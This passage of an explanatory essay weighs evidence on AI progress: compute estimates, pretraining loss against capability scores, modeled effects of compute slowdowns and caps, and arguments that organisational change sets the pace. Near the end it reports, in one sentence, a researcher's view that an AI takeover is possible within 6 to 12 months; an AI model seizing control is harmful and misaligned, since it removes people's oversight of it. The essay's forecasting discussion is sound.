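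This affects estimates of algorithmic progress made from public data. If a model used a third of the compute listed for it, its methods were three times as efficient as the data imply. Overestimates for recent models make training compute seem to grow faster, and algorithms seem to improve more slowly, than they actually did. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Replying to a post in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

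Kaplan's data also show capability rising without better pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. The last column below is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
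| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 scored well above GPT-4.5 despite a worse loss, because it had much more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, but a forecaster who predicted capability from pretraining compute alone would have ranked these models in the wrong order.

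The conversion can also change over time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported METR's estimate that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as between 2022 and 2025. Progress in the models' measured capabilities had not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

### What slower growth in computing power would do

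Computing power can be important even if it accounts for a small share of the growth. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. If better algorithms come from experiments that use a lot of computing power, a shortage of chips would slow progress in algorithms too.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker modeled how slower growth in computing power would affect AI progress. Training compute and the length of tasks AI can finish had both grown at steady rates since 2019. If investment in computing power also drives algorithmic progress, task length grows in proportion to compute growth. They then applied the slower growth in OpenAI's own projections of its computing power. In the resulting forecast, AI that completes month-long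 tasks 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would by simply extrapolating the past trend.

If growth in training compute dropped from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the recent growth rate of chip sales, it would be 57% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. By the same rule, the doubling time for task length would rise from seven months to about 12. Over three years, task length would grow eightfold instead of 35-fold.

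These delays depend on Whitfill and his colleagues' assumption that AI researchers cannot replace computing power as the source of better algorithms. That assumption rules out the feedback in the AI Futures Project's model. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic, part of the delay would disappear, though experiments would still need chips.

Even forecasters who expect AI research to be automated think limited computing power can slow it. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed limiting the share of computing power that AI companies use to make models more capable. Their example company uses 64% of its computing power this way. They roughly estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI research, by a year. This delay would be useful to policymakers, but it is modest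 for a cut of more than three-quarters, and it implies that a chip shortage would postpone the explosion they forecast, not prevent it.

### Whether people and organisations set the pace

All these models forecast what AI can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to treating capability as the main limit on what AI will change. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but think that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers redesign them.

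They also doubt that current evidence supports forecasts of automated AI research. Most tests use tasks whose results are easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on these tasks and on open-ended work. They had frontier agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

In a separate note, Narayanan argued that automating research tasks does not necessarily make research faster. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster and still need engineers. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over to AI. If so, extending a graph of automated tasks to 100%, as one method in the November update does, would not show when an automated researcher will arrive.

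Forecasters who expect automated research can answer that an AI company, unlike a hospital, can reorganise its research without waiting for regulators or customers. It can also check many improvements quickly, for example by testing whether a training method reaches a given score with less computation. These forecasters can also cite METR's estimate, which is about the pace of progress rather than the number of tasks that AI completes. Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

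Others reacted similarly to the METR report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

METR's estimate is more direct evidence about the pace of research inside AI companies than the experience of software firms is, but a single assessment with most of its best evidence redacted can't support a confident date. Kapoor and colleagues have the stronger case about the pace of change elsewhere, since faster research at Anthropic does not by itself shorten a clinical trial. An AI system able to do a researcher's work could arrive in 2027 and most workplaces could still take years to change, so the two need separate forecasts.
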